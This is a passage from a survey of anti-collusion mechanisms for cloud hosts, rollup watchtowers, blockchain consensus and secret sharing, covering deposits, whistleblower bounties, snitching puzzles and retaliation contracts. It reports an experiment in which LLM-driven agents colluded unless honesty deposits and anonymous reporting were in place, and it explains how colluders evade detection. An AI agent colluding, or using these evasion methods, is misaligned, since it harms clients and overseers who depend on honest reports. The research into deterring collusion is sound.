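Dong and colleagues analyse one job and leave repeated dealings to later work. Wang and colleagues argue that deposit schemes like Dong's stop working when a client sends out many jobs, because the profits from collusion add up and the hosts come to trust each other. In the example, a follower earns less by reporting than by staying silent if the same two hosts expect a similar job in every round, each round counts for 80% as much as the last, and a betrayed ringleader never proposes collusion again. A follower that always stays silent can expect 5 × 130 = 650. One that reports now earns 140 and then 40 a round from honest work, which adds 4 × 40 = 160, for a total of 300.

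If both hosts knew which job would be the last, the follower would report on that one. The ringleader would then not propose collusion on the last job, which would remove the follower's reason to stay silent on the job before it, and so on back to the first. But hosts seldom know when a client will leave. To make reporting more profitable than staying silent in the example, the client would need a deposit above 670, more than twice the 320 that is enough for a single job.

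## Versions for many hosts and for repeated work

The Traitor's contract covers two hosts and one job. If more hosts do the job and collusion requires all of them to send the same wrong answer, the ringleader needs more partners, any of whom may report. Under the Prisoner's contract, the ringleader in the running example stood to gain 60 from a loyal partner and lose 360 to a disloyal one, so it could accept up to about a 14% chance of betrayal. With the same amounts at stake and nine followers who decide independently, it could accept only about a 1.7% chance from each. If each follower had a 15% chance of reporting, there would be a 77% chance of at least one report.

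Larger groups are harder to analyse, because several members can act together against the rest. Biçer and Küpçü (2026), in *Delegate*, point out that earlier designs either handle only two contractors or lack a proof of security against coalitions whose members cooperate fully. They prove that their protocol is secure against such coalitions. The protocol also makes contractors submit sealed answers, so that they cannot copy answers others have posted to the smart contract.

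*Earn While You Reveal* involves many parties but keeps the two-host contest. A buyer searches for items that private lists share and rewards each party that contributed a list. The price of each item also includes two fees for extracting it. The paper reuses the contracts of Dong and colleagues with the same four amounts: a server's pay, cost and deposit, and an auditor's fee. It supports its claim of efficiency by counting operations, which grow in proportion to the number of parties and the length of their lists.

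### Watchtowers with nothing to report

A rollup is a blockchain that processes transactions away from a main chain such as Ethereum and posts the data and results there. An optimistic rollup treats each batch of transactions as correct unless someone objects. Checking costs money and almost never finds anything, so the people meant to do it may stop.

*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) pays a group of "watchtowers" to recheck every batch of transactions. A watchtower that runs the transactions obtains a fingerprint of all the intermediate steps. It combines this with its own secret key to produce a number between 0 and 1 that it cannot choose, and if the number is low enough, it can claim a bounty. The other watchtowers check the claim against their own fingerprints. A watchtower that makes a false claim loses its stake, and the challengers earn a reward.

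If watchtowers cannot make binding agreements, each does best by checking, whatever the others do. But they can bind themselves with a colluders' contract. In what Sheng and colleagues call lazy collusion, a leader posts a made-up fingerprint and a deposit, and the others each deposit the same amount. The contract takes effect only if every watchtower joins, because a single diligent outsider could challenge the rest. A member whose winning claim uses any other fingerprint forfeits its deposit to the loyal members. If the deposit is large enough, there are two equilibria, one where every watchtower is diligent and one where every watchtower is lazy, and they all earn more in the lazy one.

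The remedy is a bounty for the first whistleblower. The informer pays a deposit and submits the correct fingerprint, which it can get only by doing the work, and the program then settles the dispute. As under the Traitor's contract, the informer also keeps its promise to the colluders, by using the made-up fingerprint for its claims. Reporting pays more than staying lazy if the bounty exceeds the sum of four amounts:

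- the income the informer would expect from staying lazy,
- the cost of settling the dispute,
- the average loss of its own stake,
- the cost of doing the work.

Sheng and colleagues give an example in which checking a batch costs 1 and settling a dispute costs 100,000. With ten watchtowers, each has a stake of just over 100,009 and about a 20% chance of winning in each batch. Each colluder needs a deposit above 18,514, and the whistleblower's bounty must exceed 120,572. With 100 watchtowers, the minimum bounty falls to 102,281, because each watchtower submits claims less often and so risks its stake less often.

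Confiscated stakes could cover this on average. About two of ten lazy watchtowers submit a false claim in each batch, so the operator could confiscate roughly 206,000. In one batch out of ten, however, nobody wins, so there is no false claim to punish.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that, with the whistleblower's bounty, the only equilibrium is for every watchtower to check independently. The result covers only pure strategies, in which each watchtower chooses one action with certainty, and it requires that nobody can trace the report. They object that the output of Dong and colleagues' Traitor's contract could reveal the traitor. They propose creating a new whistleblower contract on request, after the period for claiming bounties has ended, so that a colluders' contract cannot refer to its address in advance. They were still designing this part.

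The basic system ran on an Ethereum test network, where ten operators on three continents watched two rollups. A bounty claim used about 380,000 units of gas, roughly as much as swapping one digital token for another. But this version assumed no collusion. Its contracts handled registration, bounties and alerts, but not the whistleblower's bounty, which exists only as a proof.

The normal rewards may also be too low. Sheng and colleagues estimate that a bounty of about $0.03 a batch would persuade a watchtower to secure about $56,000 of transactions at a 6% annual return. But their calculation counts the cost of checking only for the batches in which the watchtower wins. At that bounty a watchtower barely covers its costs, and it would need about $0.05 a batch to earn 6%.

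### How the bounty grows with the colluders' deposit

The cloud example shows the effect of the colluders' deposit more clearly. Suppose ten hosts do the job on the earlier terms: pay of 100, a cost of 60, a deposit of 320 and a recomputation fee of 250. If all ten send the same wrong answer, each gains 60. The client promises the first informer its deposit back, pay for the job, and a bounty.

An informer gives up the 60. It may also lose its deposit *t* in the colluders' contract, if the other hosts can prove to the program that it reported them. If the chance of this is *q*, the bounty must exceed

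60 + *q* × *t*.

| Colluders' deposit *t* | Bounty needed if the report stays secret | If there is a 10% chance of exposure | If exposure is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | 60 | 101 | 470 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 160 | 1,060 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 360 | 3,060 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 1,060 | 10,060 |

The client can take 2,880 from the other nine hosts, which leaves 2,630 for a bounty after the recomputation. The colluders can cancel a bounty of that size with deposits of more than 2,570 each if exposure is certain, or more than 25,700 each if the chance of exposure is 10%. With only two hosts, the client would have 70 left for a bounty, and a deposit above 100 would cancel it at a 10% chance of exposure.

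A bounty of 2,630 is also safe against hosts that stage a report and share the bounty. The ten hosts together would lose 210 by doing this, because the recomputation fee is paid to someone outside the group, while honest work would earn them 400.

### Deposits for reporters

In *Breaking the Secret*, the informer's reward also comes from the other colluders. Each robot or other agent locks up an honesty deposit when it joins the system. The first agent to make a valid report receives the honesty deposits of all the other colluders, so an informer in a group of five collects four. To report, an agent must lock up a reporting deposit of the same size, which it loses if the accused agents do not then behave as it predicted. A report made after the damage has begun earns nothing, so an agent cannot profit from the collusion and then collect the reward.

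The reward for informing has to be at least as large as a colluder's share of the profit. In the worst case, the colluders take every task. Two colluders would each get half the profit, and the informer would collect one deposit, so each deposit must be at least half the profit from all the tasks. Five colluders would each get a fifth, and the informer would collect four deposits, so a deposit of a twentieth of the profit would be enough. The scheme sets the deposit high enough to break up a pair, because a pair is the hardest group to break up.

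Colluders can still demand deposits from one another. The paper's security goal requires a reward greater than the colluders' deposit, but its own analysis has the colluders choose a deposit greater than the reward. These conditions cannot both hold, so the scheme depends on hiding the informer. It does this with a ring signature, which proves that someone in a group signed a message without showing who. In a system of ten agents, an outsider has a one in ten chance of guessing who the informer is. But if only two agents colluded, the one that stayed silent knows who reported it.

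Colluders who learn of a report could also abandon the plan, so that the report looks false and the informer loses its reporting deposit. The paper argues that the colluders' agreement would compensate the informer with the deposits of the agents who withdraw. This protection depends on the agreement's terms. Under Sheng and colleagues' version of lazy collusion, every member gets its deposit back if all of them break the deal, so the informer would have to carry out its own part to collect anything.

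The researchers tested the scheme on agents controlled by language models. Without an honesty deposit, the agents always colluded. With the least random setting, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000, ten times the pay for one task, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped at 2,000. With the most random setting, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero for all the models.

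The informer's anonymity and reward both mattered. At a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate was 63% with the full scheme and 85% without anonymity. Without the reward, DeepSeek's collusion rate climbed back to 53% at a deposit of 4,000, so penalties alone did not reliably stop collusion.

In a physical test, two robot arms competed to pick up two blocks. One arm offered a robot car a share of its profit for blocking the other arm. Once the prompts included the reporting rules, the agents avoided collusion, and several said they would report it.

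These are rare observations of how potential informers respond to such a contract, but the agents reacted to a description of the rules and had no money of their own to lose. The deposits were also much smaller than the paper's formula suggests. With 1,000 tasks paying 100 each, a deposit of 2,000 satisfies the formula only if the profit on each task is 4 or less.

### When one informer cannot stop the attack

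In the cloud example, a single report is enough to stop the collusion because it makes the client recompute the answer. In *TRAP*, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2021) study an attack that can succeed despite several defections. The computers that run a blockchain use a consensus protocol to agree on each new block of transactions. If colluders get two groups of honest participants to accept different blocks, they can spend the same money twice. Attackers double-spent $5.6 million on Ethereum Classic in 2020.

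Suppose that of 100 participants, 55 are honest, 15 will attack whatever they lose, and 30 are rational and join the attack for money. A block needs 67 signatures. The attackers split the honest participants into groups of 27 and 28 that sign different blocks, and sign both blocks themselves, which gives the blocks 72 and 73 signatures. If five attackers defect, the blocks still have 67 and 68 signatures, so it takes a sixth defector to stop the attack.

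Anyone who holds a participant's signatures on both blocks can prove the fraud. *TRAP* adds a stage before a block becomes final in which participants post sealed messages and open them later. A colluder that wants the reward must put its evidence in a sealed message before it can see whether enough others have defected. This stops malicious colluders from threatening to claim the reward as soon as somebody else betrays them. The protocol then rewards one defector at random, and the other defectors lose their deposits along with the rest of the attackers.

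If the attack would bring in 1,000,000, each rational attacker's share is about 33,333. *TRAP* sets the reward at 33 deposits, the minimum it is sure to confiscate from the others. With six defectors, each has a one in six chance of winning 33 deposits and a five in six chance of losing one, so it expects to gain 28/6 of a deposit. This is more than its share of the loot if the deposit is above about 7,143, and at that deposit the reward is about 236,000. To cover other mixtures of malicious and rational attackers, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli recommend a deposit slightly above 1/33 of the loot, which makes the reward slightly more than all of the loot.

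Srivastava and Gujar (2024), in *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority*, found a second equilibrium, in which the rational attackers all go ahead and the system is insecure. An attacker that expects the other 29 to attack earns 33,333 by joining them. If it defects alone, the attack still succeeds and it earns nothing. The attackers also earn more as a group in this equilibrium than they would through betrayal. Over repeated rounds, they can strengthen the equilibrium by agreeing to stop colluding for good if any of them defects. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's argument for defecting works only for an attacker that expects five others to defect too. A larger reward does not solve this, because a lone defector never receives it.

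In Srivastava and Gujar's own protocol, honest participants compare signatures and collect the evidence themselves, so it does not rely on defectors. Srivastava and Gujar prove that honesty is every rational participant's best choice, whatever the others do, if malicious participants make up less than a quarter of the total and all potential attackers less than half. The result holds only for attackers who profit from getting two blocks accepted. Attackers who profit from stalling the system can stay silent, which looks the same as a slow connection. Both papers offer proofs rather than tests.

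### Reputation across jobs

Repeated work also weakened the Traitor's contract in the two-host example, where a follower could expect 650 by always staying silent but only 300 by reporting. Wang and colleagues try to avoid an endless race to raise deposits by having the contract that assigns a job also update a reputation certificate for each host, which later clients consider when choosing whom to hire. They argue that a host would lose far more in future work than it could earn by colluding repeatedly.

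In the example, successful collusion raises the ringleader's profit by 30 a round, which is worth 150 over time. A report costs it 390 in the first round, after which it can return to honest work, so it would propose collusion if it thought the chance of a report was below 150 / 540, or 28%. If it has ten such clients and a bad certificate would cost it all of them from the next round on, the loss rises by 1,600 and the limit falls to 150 / 2,140, or 7%, about the same as for a single job.

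The follower's choice is harder to change. Its certificate stays clean as long as nobody detects the collusion, so silence is still worth 650. Reporting would be the better choice only if a good reputation brought the informer more than two extra jobs in every later round. Otherwise the client needs another way to detect wrong answers, such as occasionally recomputing a job even when the answers match.

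Wang and colleagues have the informer report before the colluders sign a binding deal, so the informer has no colluders' deposit to lose. Wang and colleagues ran their contracts on an Ethereum network and found their scheme the most effective of those they compared, though this test cannot show how much real cloud companies would value a certificate. But if the ringleader drops the plan after an early report, it forfeits nothing to the informer, and both hosts send the right answer. Recomputing the answer then reveals no error, so the client needs other evidence that the proposal was made.

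## Proving that a secret has been pieced together

Hosts that pool their shares leave no trace that the client can check, and if a program paid informers on their word alone, liars could take an honest host's deposit. Cryptographers have therefore looked for ways to ensure that recovering a secret leaves evidence. The simplest candidate is the secret itself, because a host that can state it before the release date must have learned it from somewhere.

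### The secret as its own evidence

A program can recognise a secret without storing it. Suppose the secret is 5, as in the straight-line example. The program stores 93, the remainder after dividing 64 to the power of 5 by 103. When someone submits 5, the program repeats the calculation and gets 93, and no other number from 0 to 16 gives that result. Real systems use much larger numbers, so nobody can work back from the stored remainder to the secret.

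Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag (2019), in *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, apply this kind of check to groups that hold shares of a key. In their lottery example, 250 participants each deposit 10,000, and any 226 of them can produce the random number that decides the winner. If 226 produce it while tickets are on sale, they can buy the winning ticket. But any one of them can then submit the number as evidence to the program, which takes all 250 deposits, pays the informer 225 of them and destroys the rest. Anyone who submits false evidence loses a deposit.

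The lottery takes in 1,000,000, so each of 226 colluders could expect at most about 4,400, while an informer would gain 2.24 million after losing its own deposit. Yakira and colleagues conclude that collusion is irrational as long as nobody controls 113 of the places, which would take deposits of 1.13 million. But the rule needs many participants. With two hosts that must both cooperate, the same formula would pay the informer one deposit, which only replaces the one it lost.

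Participants who took no part in the collusion lose their deposits too, because the evidence shows only that some group recovered the number. Letting an informer submit another participant's share as evidence against that participant would be worse, because a group that reaches the threshold can work out everybody's share. In the straight-line example, the hosts with shares 8 and 11 can draw the line, read off the third host's share, 14, and accuse that host of leaking it.

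*Economically Viable Randomness* (Yakira, Grayevsky and colleagues, 2020) describes a later design that pays the informer all the deposits. Suppose 300 participants each deposit one coin. Recovering the number takes more than 200 shares, the lottery must keep its prizes below 100 coins, and an informer receives all 300. A participant who has recovered the number early therefore earns at least three times as much by reporting it as by stealing all the prizes.

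The informer can have the reward paid to any account, even one that nobody connects with it, so colluders cannot rely on a member's promise to give the reward up. A member could still pledge its other money, so Yakira and colleagues assume that no participant's deposits and spare coins together exceed a third of the pot. Under this assumption, they prove that no group can agree on a way to cheat that its own members would stick to. Two hosts can never satisfy the assumption, since each provides half of the pot.

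In *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and Kate, 2021), agents hold messages that should stay locked until a condition set by the sender is met. Until then, anyone who has the recovered key can use it to withdraw the deposits of all the other agents.

### Fining only the colluders

Gong and colleagues study how much such rules cost hosts that did not collude. In their first mechanism, the first host to prove that it knows something about the secret gets a reward, and all the others pay a penalty. The mechanism does not depend on how the hosts collude, so it also covers hosts that rent a cloud computer to process their shares in encrypted form. It works if every group large enough to recover the secret contains at least two rational hosts, because each must fear that the other will report first.

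Suppose any three of seven hosts can recover the secret. If two hosts are malicious and do not mind losing money, a third can join them, report first and keep the reward. The other four then pay penalties even though they did not collude.

The second mechanism restricts which groups can recover the secret. There are 35 possible groups of three, but the client shares the secret so that only these seven can do it:

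1-2-3, 1-4-5, 1-6-7, 2-4-6, 2-5-7, 3-4-7, 3-5-6.

Any two hosts appear together in exactly one group. If hosts 1 and 4 report, the remaining colluder must be host 5, and only host 5 pays.

This deduction fails if two groups collude at about the same time. Suppose 1-4-5 and 3-5-6 both do, and hosts 1 and 3 report first. The only group that contains both is 1-2-3, so host 2 would pay although it did nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore penalise a late reporter whenever three or more hosts report. Once two members of one group have reported, colluders from another group do better not to report, so they don't interfere with the deduction.

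With this rule, honest hosts do not lose money even if two of the seven are malicious. Gong and colleagues also prove that no rule can fully protect honest hosts unless part of a group is always enough to identify the rest, so the usual "any three of seven" rule cannot fully protect them. But the restriction means that deterrence requires all seven hosts to be rational, and that three missing hosts, rather than five, can block a legitimate recovery. A version with 13 hosts in groups of four tolerates one malicious host.

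### How colluders avoid leaving evidence

A host that knows the whole secret can submit it, but colluders may not need to learn the whole secret. Suppose the secret is a sealed auction bid, again 5, and two hosts hold the shares 8 and 11. Doubling the first share and subtracting the second gives the bid, 16 − 11 = 5. If the hosts do this calculation inside MPC and reveal only whether the result is below 9, they learn something a rival bidder would pay for. Neither host sees the bid or the other's share, so neither can submit them.

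Dziembowski and colleagues call this the MPC attack. Yakira and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the lottery could use it to compute the winning ticket together while keeping the random number hidden even from themselves. They advise picking the winner by a calculation that is slow inside MPC.

Signed shares don't help here because no share changes hands. They also let a dishonest client frame a host for profit. The client can give host 2 a signed copy of host 1's share, have host 2 report the "leak", and split host 1's deposit with host 2.

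A client that chose the secret could use the same trick with the secret itself. The lottery avoids this problem because the participants generate the random number jointly and nobody knows it in advance. But a client that wants hosts to store its own secret already knows it.

### Punishability and unframability

Dziembowski and colleagues turn these two failures into requirements for a scheme they call secret sharing with snitching. The first is punishability, which means that if hosts learn anything about the secret without permission, at least one of them must get evidence that the program will accept as grounds for punishing another. Colluders who recover the secret only 30% of the time must therefore leave usable evidence about 30% of the time.

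The second requirement is unframability, which means that nobody can produce evidence against a host that followed the rules, even if the client and all the other hosts conspire against it.

Punishability and unframability together also imply that a group below the threshold learns nothing if the other hosts stay honest. Suppose such a group, whose members trust each other completely, did learn something. By punishability, a member would then have evidence against someone outside the group. But everyone outside is honest, so by unframability no such evidence can exist.

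### A puzzle that one machine has to solve

The construction relies on MPC being very slow at hashing. Hash functions such as SHA-256 have no algebraic structure that MPC can exploit. Yakira and colleagues cite a test in which seven parties took about 20 seconds to compute one SHA-256 hash jointly over a fast local network, roughly ten million times longer than the two microseconds or so a single machine would need. Dziembowski and colleagues assume that hosts can compute a few hashes inside MPC but not huge numbers of them.

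They start with a simplified scheme in which the client is honest:

1. The client picks a long random number *X* and splits it into one piece per host, so that recovering *X* takes every piece.
2. It picks a short random number *Y* and gives it to nobody.
3. It sends the program *Z*, the hash of *X* and *Y* together, and gives the hosts the secret, encrypted with a key made from *X* and *Y*.
4. To recover the secret, the hosts combine their pieces into *X*. One of them then tries every possible *Y* until the hash matches *Z*.

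The host that did the search now knows both *X* and *Y*. If it submits them before the release date, the program computes a single hash and compares it with *Z*. A match proves that somebody combined the pieces.

Colluders who want to avoid creating this proof must keep *X* hidden inside MPC and do the search there. If *Y* has 24 bits, it has about 16.8 million possible values, so a search takes 8.4 million tries on average. At the speeds above, that takes 17 seconds on a single machine but more than five years inside MPC if the tries run one after another.

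One flaw in the simplified scheme is that colluders might find the right *Y* early by luck and finish inside MPC. Dziembowski and colleagues therefore use many puzzles, for example 128, and derive the decryption key from the first binary digit of every answer. The colluders then have to solve nearly all the puzzles, while the solution to any one is enough for a proof.

The other flaw is that the client knows *X* and *Y* and could frame the hosts. In the full scheme, each host chooses its own pieces at random, and the client chooses only the *Y*s. The client and the hosts compute the 128 hashes jointly inside MPC, so the client never sees any *X*. Each of them then sends the results to the program, and if the results differ, the process ends before the client hands out the encrypted secret. A host that keeps its pieces to itself can't be framed, because nobody else can work out *X* without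 them.

When recovering the secret requires every host's piece, a proof that it was recovered shows that all the hosts gave up their pieces. The contract can then fine one of them, or everyone except the informer.

### What the puzzles cost

The client has to estimate how many hashes colluders could compute inside MPC before the release date. If the secret must stay hidden for 30 days, one group computing a hash every 20 seconds could compute about 130,000. To allow for faster methods and parallel computation, a cautious client might plan for roughly a thousand times as many, about 134 million. Dziembowski and colleagues' formula then gives 128 puzzles with 24-digit answers.

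| Task | Hashes | Time at the speeds above |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the puzzles inside MPC | 128 | 43 minutes |
| Recovering the secret on one machine | about 1.07 billion | 36 minutes |
| Recovering the secret inside MPC | about 1.07 billion | about 680 years |
| Checking a proof | 1 | microseconds |

Colluders who used all 134 million allowed hashes would solve about 16 of the 128 puzzles and still have to guess the other 112 bits of the key.

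Legitimate recovery is also slow by design, since it always takes about eight times as many hashes as the client allows for colluders. This is acceptable for a document that becomes public after a month, but not for a secret that the hosts need every second.

### When some of the hosts are enough

A threshold scheme takes more care to design. If a designer splits the key into shares and locks each host's share in a puzzle that the host can open with any one partner, two hosts with the same owner can open each other's shares without risk. If enough hosts have such a partner, they can pool the opened shares and leave no evidence.

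Dziembowski and colleagues therefore split every share a second time. Each host must open puzzles with enough hosts to reach the threshold before it can read its own share. The researchers assume that any group of hosts that trust one another completely is smaller than the threshold, so every colluder has to open at least one puzzle with a host that might betray it.

Suppose any two of hosts A, B and C can recover the secret. The client sets up nine sets of puzzles, one for each ordered pair, including each host paired with itself. If A and B collude, A must open a set with B to read B's share, and B must open a set with A to read A's. Evidence from these sets can implicate only A or B, because they don't involve C's pieces. The threshold version therefore identifies a specific host without the restricted groups that Gong and colleagues need.

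The number of joint hashes needed for setup grows with the square of the number of hosts. Three hosts need 9 × 128 = 1,152 joint hashes, which take more than six hours at 20 seconds each, and ten hosts need 12,800, which take about three days. Dziembowski and colleagues prove that the scheme is secure but do not report a working system. They also do not settle how well real hash functions fit their assumption.

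### Whoever does the search holds the evidence

Punishability guarantees only that at least one colluder can inform. Dziembowski and colleagues give the example of colluders who send all their data to one agreed leader. Only the leader then holds evidence, so the others cannot prove anything.

This changes the balance between a ringleader and a follower. The ringleader can ask the follower for its pieces, run the search itself and send back the secret. The follower then cannot report the ringleader, so the threat that was supposed to deter the proposal disappears. Instead, the follower's fear of losing its deposit protects the client, because sending its pieces gives the ringleader the means to take that deposit. If the follower insists on running the search, the ringleader bears the risk. If they exchange pieces, each can report the other, which recreates the race to report that leniency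 programmes try to start.

Denying the reward to ringleaders would remove this protection, so for secret sharing the client should pay whichever host brings the evidence, even the one that proposed the collusion. Dziembowski and colleagues leave the size of rewards to later work and suggest only that an informer might receive part of the cheaters' deposits.

### Helpers that keep quiet

The puzzle works because each colluder distrusts the others. If they all trust an outsider, they can send it their pieces, let it search at full speed and receive only the secret. Only the outsider then has the evidence. The 2024 scheme does not cover this case.

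Bormet and colleagues, including all four designers of that scheme, announced a stronger version in June 2025. Their protocol stays secure even when the colluders can use a trusted third party, such as a smart contract. It also removes the joint hashing from the setup, so honest hosts no longer compute any hashes inside MPC. A designer can then choose a hash function that is as unsuited to MPC as possible, which makes collusion harder without slowing the honest hosts.

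### A separate proof for every message

Once the hosts have legitimately recovered a secret, their knowledge of it is no longer evidence of collusion. Secret sharing with snitching therefore suits secrets that are opened once, such as sealed bids, votes and documents under embargo, rather than an AI model's weights, which should stay hidden while the hosts use them.

Threshold encryption is better suited to repeated use. The hosts hold shares of a decryption key, anyone can encrypt a message to them, and decrypting it takes a minimum number of hosts. *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs* (Chiang, David and colleagues, 2024) gives each message its own puzzle. The sender picks a random input and runs it through a function that is infeasible to compute inside MPC. The sender then hides the message with the function's output and encrypts the input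 for the hosts.

To read the message, the hosts must decrypt the input and run the function, which requires at least one of them to see the input. That host can produce a "self-incriminating proof" that it knows both the hidden values and one of the key shares. The proof doesn't show which share the host knows, so it reveals that the hosts decrypted this message but doesn't identify any of them. The sender also knows the hidden values but has no key share, so it cannot make the proof alone. Because every message has its own puzzle, the hosts can decrypt some messages with permission and still incriminate themselves by decrypting others without it.

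Chiang and colleagues rely mainly on reputation to deter collusion. A firm that sells decryption as a service loses its customers if anyone publishes a proof that a secret has been pieced together. They have in mind services that compare banks' confidential loan data, where one bank might bribe the operators to decrypt a rival's figures. To combine their proofs with deposits, a client would have to fine every host, as in the lottery.

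Chiang and colleagues also consider a single host that holds the whole decryption key. Such a host could delete its proof, so their scheme forces it to publish the proof before it can read a message. The message opens only when the host shows a later blockchain state that contains its signature for that message. Groups of hosts could use the same method, but Chiang and colleagues consider it too expensive in that case, and unnecessary if at least one host is honest.

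### Tracing a key that the hosts sold

All these schemes rely on evidence from a host, but when hosts sell a key to an outsider, the buyer can also expose them. In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem observe that such a sale is currently free of risk. If there are enough sellers to reach the threshold, they can derive a master key that carries no trace of who made it, or compute and sell the key shares of innocent hosts instead of their own.

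Boneh and colleagues assume that the sellers will instead build a decoder, a program that decrypts messages while hiding the keys it contains. A whistleblower passes this program to an investigator, who sends it specially prepared messages and watches which ones it decrypts. In the usual form of this method, each test message is made so that certain keys cannot decrypt it. If the program stops working when host 4's key is excluded, it probably contains that key. In the new scheme, the investigator can identify, without reading the decoder's code, at least one member of the group that built it.

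A group of hosts smaller than the threshold can sell a decoder that still needs help from other hosts. If the decoder works whenever it gets enough help, the investigator can trace it. If it accepts help only from exactly the number of hosts that are missing, tracing can be impossible, and the investigator can only confirm a suspicion about a particular group. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024) extends the idea to hosts that sell shares of a stored secret.

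Colluding hosts can defeat the test by selling an anonymous decryption service instead of a program, and shutting it down when they receive a strange message. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for the similar case of devices that remember earlier queries. Boneh and colleagues think buyers would dislike a decryption service, because the hosts would see each message first and could use it themselves. Two hosts that want the secret for their own use need not build a decoder, and Dziembowski and colleagues point out that tracing does not cover the MPC attack.

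A smart contract that takes deposits must itself check the tracing result, and not every scheme allows this. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) addresses tracing that anyone can verify.

### Bounties for a single stolen share

Some evidence can exist before anyone has recovered the secret. *CrudiTEE* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a cryptocurrency wallet whose signing key is split into shares held on several pieces of secure hardware. A thief may be able to extract the shares one at a time, for instance by timing certain calculations on the hardware. A program pays a bounty to anyone who proves they know a share, and the wallet then stops working until the operator has replaced the shares.

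The size of the bounty affects when a thief stops stealing. In Zhou and colleagues' simplest example, a key has three shares that each cost $0.80 to steal and sell for $1. Without a bounty, the thief steals all three and makes $0.60. A bounty of $1.01 per share would encourage the thief to steal all three and would cost the operator $3.03. A single payment of $1.41, however many shares the thief has, is the smallest bounty that works, because the thief can stop after the first share with a profit of $0.61. Zhou and colleagues also model thieves whose costs and chances of success are uncertain, and choose the bounty by simulating when such a thief would stop.

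The operator itself could extract the shares much more easily, so it puts up a deposit. If a user finds a signature that she did not approve, she reports it to the program, and the operator must produce a signed record of her approval or pay compensation. This works for signing keys because using a stolen key produces a public signature, but not for confidential documents, which a thief can read without leaving public evidence.

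A client could offer a similar bounty to its hosts. If recovering the secret takes three hosts and a ringleader sends its share to one follower, the follower could prove the leak while the secret was still safe. But a host could give its own share to a friend and collect the bounty through the friend, unless secure hardware keeps the host from reading the share. Colluders who work inside MPC would never see each other's shares, so they would have no leaked share to report.

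### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What creates the evidence | Who can produce it | Whom it implicates | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed shares | A host passes on its share and leaves the signature on | The recipient, or a dishonest client with an accomplice | The host that owned the share | The client is honest, and colluders make no effort to hide |
| Yakira and colleagues, 2020 | Somebody recovers the secret early | Anyone who knows the secret | Nobody in particular, so all lose their deposits | Nobody knew the secret beforehand, and no participant is too rich |
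| Gong and colleagues, first mechanism | A host learns something about the secret | Any host that can prove its knowledge | Everyone except the first reporter | Each group that can recover the secret has two rational hosts |
| Gong and colleagues, second mechanism | A host learns something about the secret | Enough reporters to identify their group | The rest of that group | Only certain groups can recover the secret |
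| Dziembowski and colleagues | One machine solves a puzzle | The host that did the search | A host that gave up its pieces | Mass hashing is infeasible inside MPC, and colluders have no trusted helper |
| Chiang and colleagues | The hosts decrypt a message | At least one host that took part | Nobody in particular | The puzzle is infeasible inside MPC |
| Boneh and colleagues | Hosts sell a decoder | An investigator with access to the decoder | At least one seller | The decoder does not remember earlier tests |
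| Zhou and colleagues | A thief extracts one share | The thief | Nobody in particular | Secure hardware hides the shares from everyone else |

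## When colluders can punish the informer

The client offers a reward so that a host with proof of collusion will report it, but the colluders can counter with a penalty for reporting. Before they pool their shares, each pays a deposit into a smart contract they set up, which takes the money if anyone reports them. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion and compare it to the Mafia's code of silence.

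Threats between criminals are often empty, because carrying them out hurts the person who made them. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, point out that a smart contract removes this weakness, because a player can commit in advance to an action that will later hurt it and the program will carry it out. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) examines which games keep the same outcome when players can add such contracts in any order. Of two designs for trading without a middleman, only one did. A client that hires hosts also has to publish its rules before the hosts collude, so the colluders can read them and design their penalty to fit.

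### Three games

Kelkar and colleagues build their model in three layers. In the base game, *n* hosts hold a secret that takes all of them to recover, and each chooses to collude or stay honest. If all collude, each earns the collusion gain *V*. Otherwise, nobody earns anything. Without a contract, everyone colluding is an equilibrium and the best outcome for every host.

The whistleblowing game adds the client's contract, which collects a deposit *D* from each host in advance. Once the hosts have colluded, at least one of them holds proof and can send it to the client's program. Reports are anonymous, so one host can send several, and the program can only count them. For each number of reports, the client's rules set a fine of up to *D* for each host and a reward for each report. The rewards cannot add up to more than the fines. The game assumes that colluders keep *V* even if someone reports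 them, as they would with a stolen secret.

If the colluders cannot retaliate, a deposit slightly above *V* is enough to prevent collusion. Suppose three hosts would each gain 100 by colluding and each has deposited 101. If exactly one host reports, the program takes all three deposits and pays the informer 102. If more than one reports, it takes the deposits and pays nobody. A host whose partners stay silent gains 1 by reporting, so they will not all stay silent. Once anyone reports, at least two hosts have gained 100 and lost 101. Some host can foresee that it will be one of them, so it refuses to collude.

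In the retaliation game, the hosts also sign a retaliation contract and pay a second deposit into it. The contract reads the number of reports from the client's program, which is public, and charges each member based on it. It can also take money from an informer and share it among the others, but it cannot pay out more than it takes in. Colluders defeat the client's rules if they can find a retaliation contract under which colluding is an equilibrium and no member ends up worse off than an honest host.

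### Why a large enough deposit keeps everyone silent

Kelkar and colleagues prove that colluders can defeat any set of rules with a deposit of *D* if each of them puts (*n* − 1) × *D* into a retaliation contract. The contract needs only one clause, which destroys every member's deposit if the client's program receives any report.

1. The client's program pays out no more than it collects. If it fines each host *F*, which is at most *D*, the informers together receive at most *n* × *F*.
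2. A host that receives all of this has also paid *F* itself. Its net gain from reporting is therefore at most (*n* − 1) × *F*, which is at most (*n* − 1) × *D*.
3. The report also costs the host its deposit in the retaliation contract, which is (*n* − 1) × *D*, so it cannot come out ahead.
4. If nobody reports, each host keeps *V* and gets both deposits back. No host gains by being the one to break the silence.
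5. The hosts can foresee this before they collude. Each expects to earn *V* by colluding and nothing by staying honest, so colluding is an equilibrium.

For example, with two hosts and *D* = 120, an informer can collect at most both deposits, or 240. Half of that was its own money, so it gains 120 and loses 120 in the retaliation contract.

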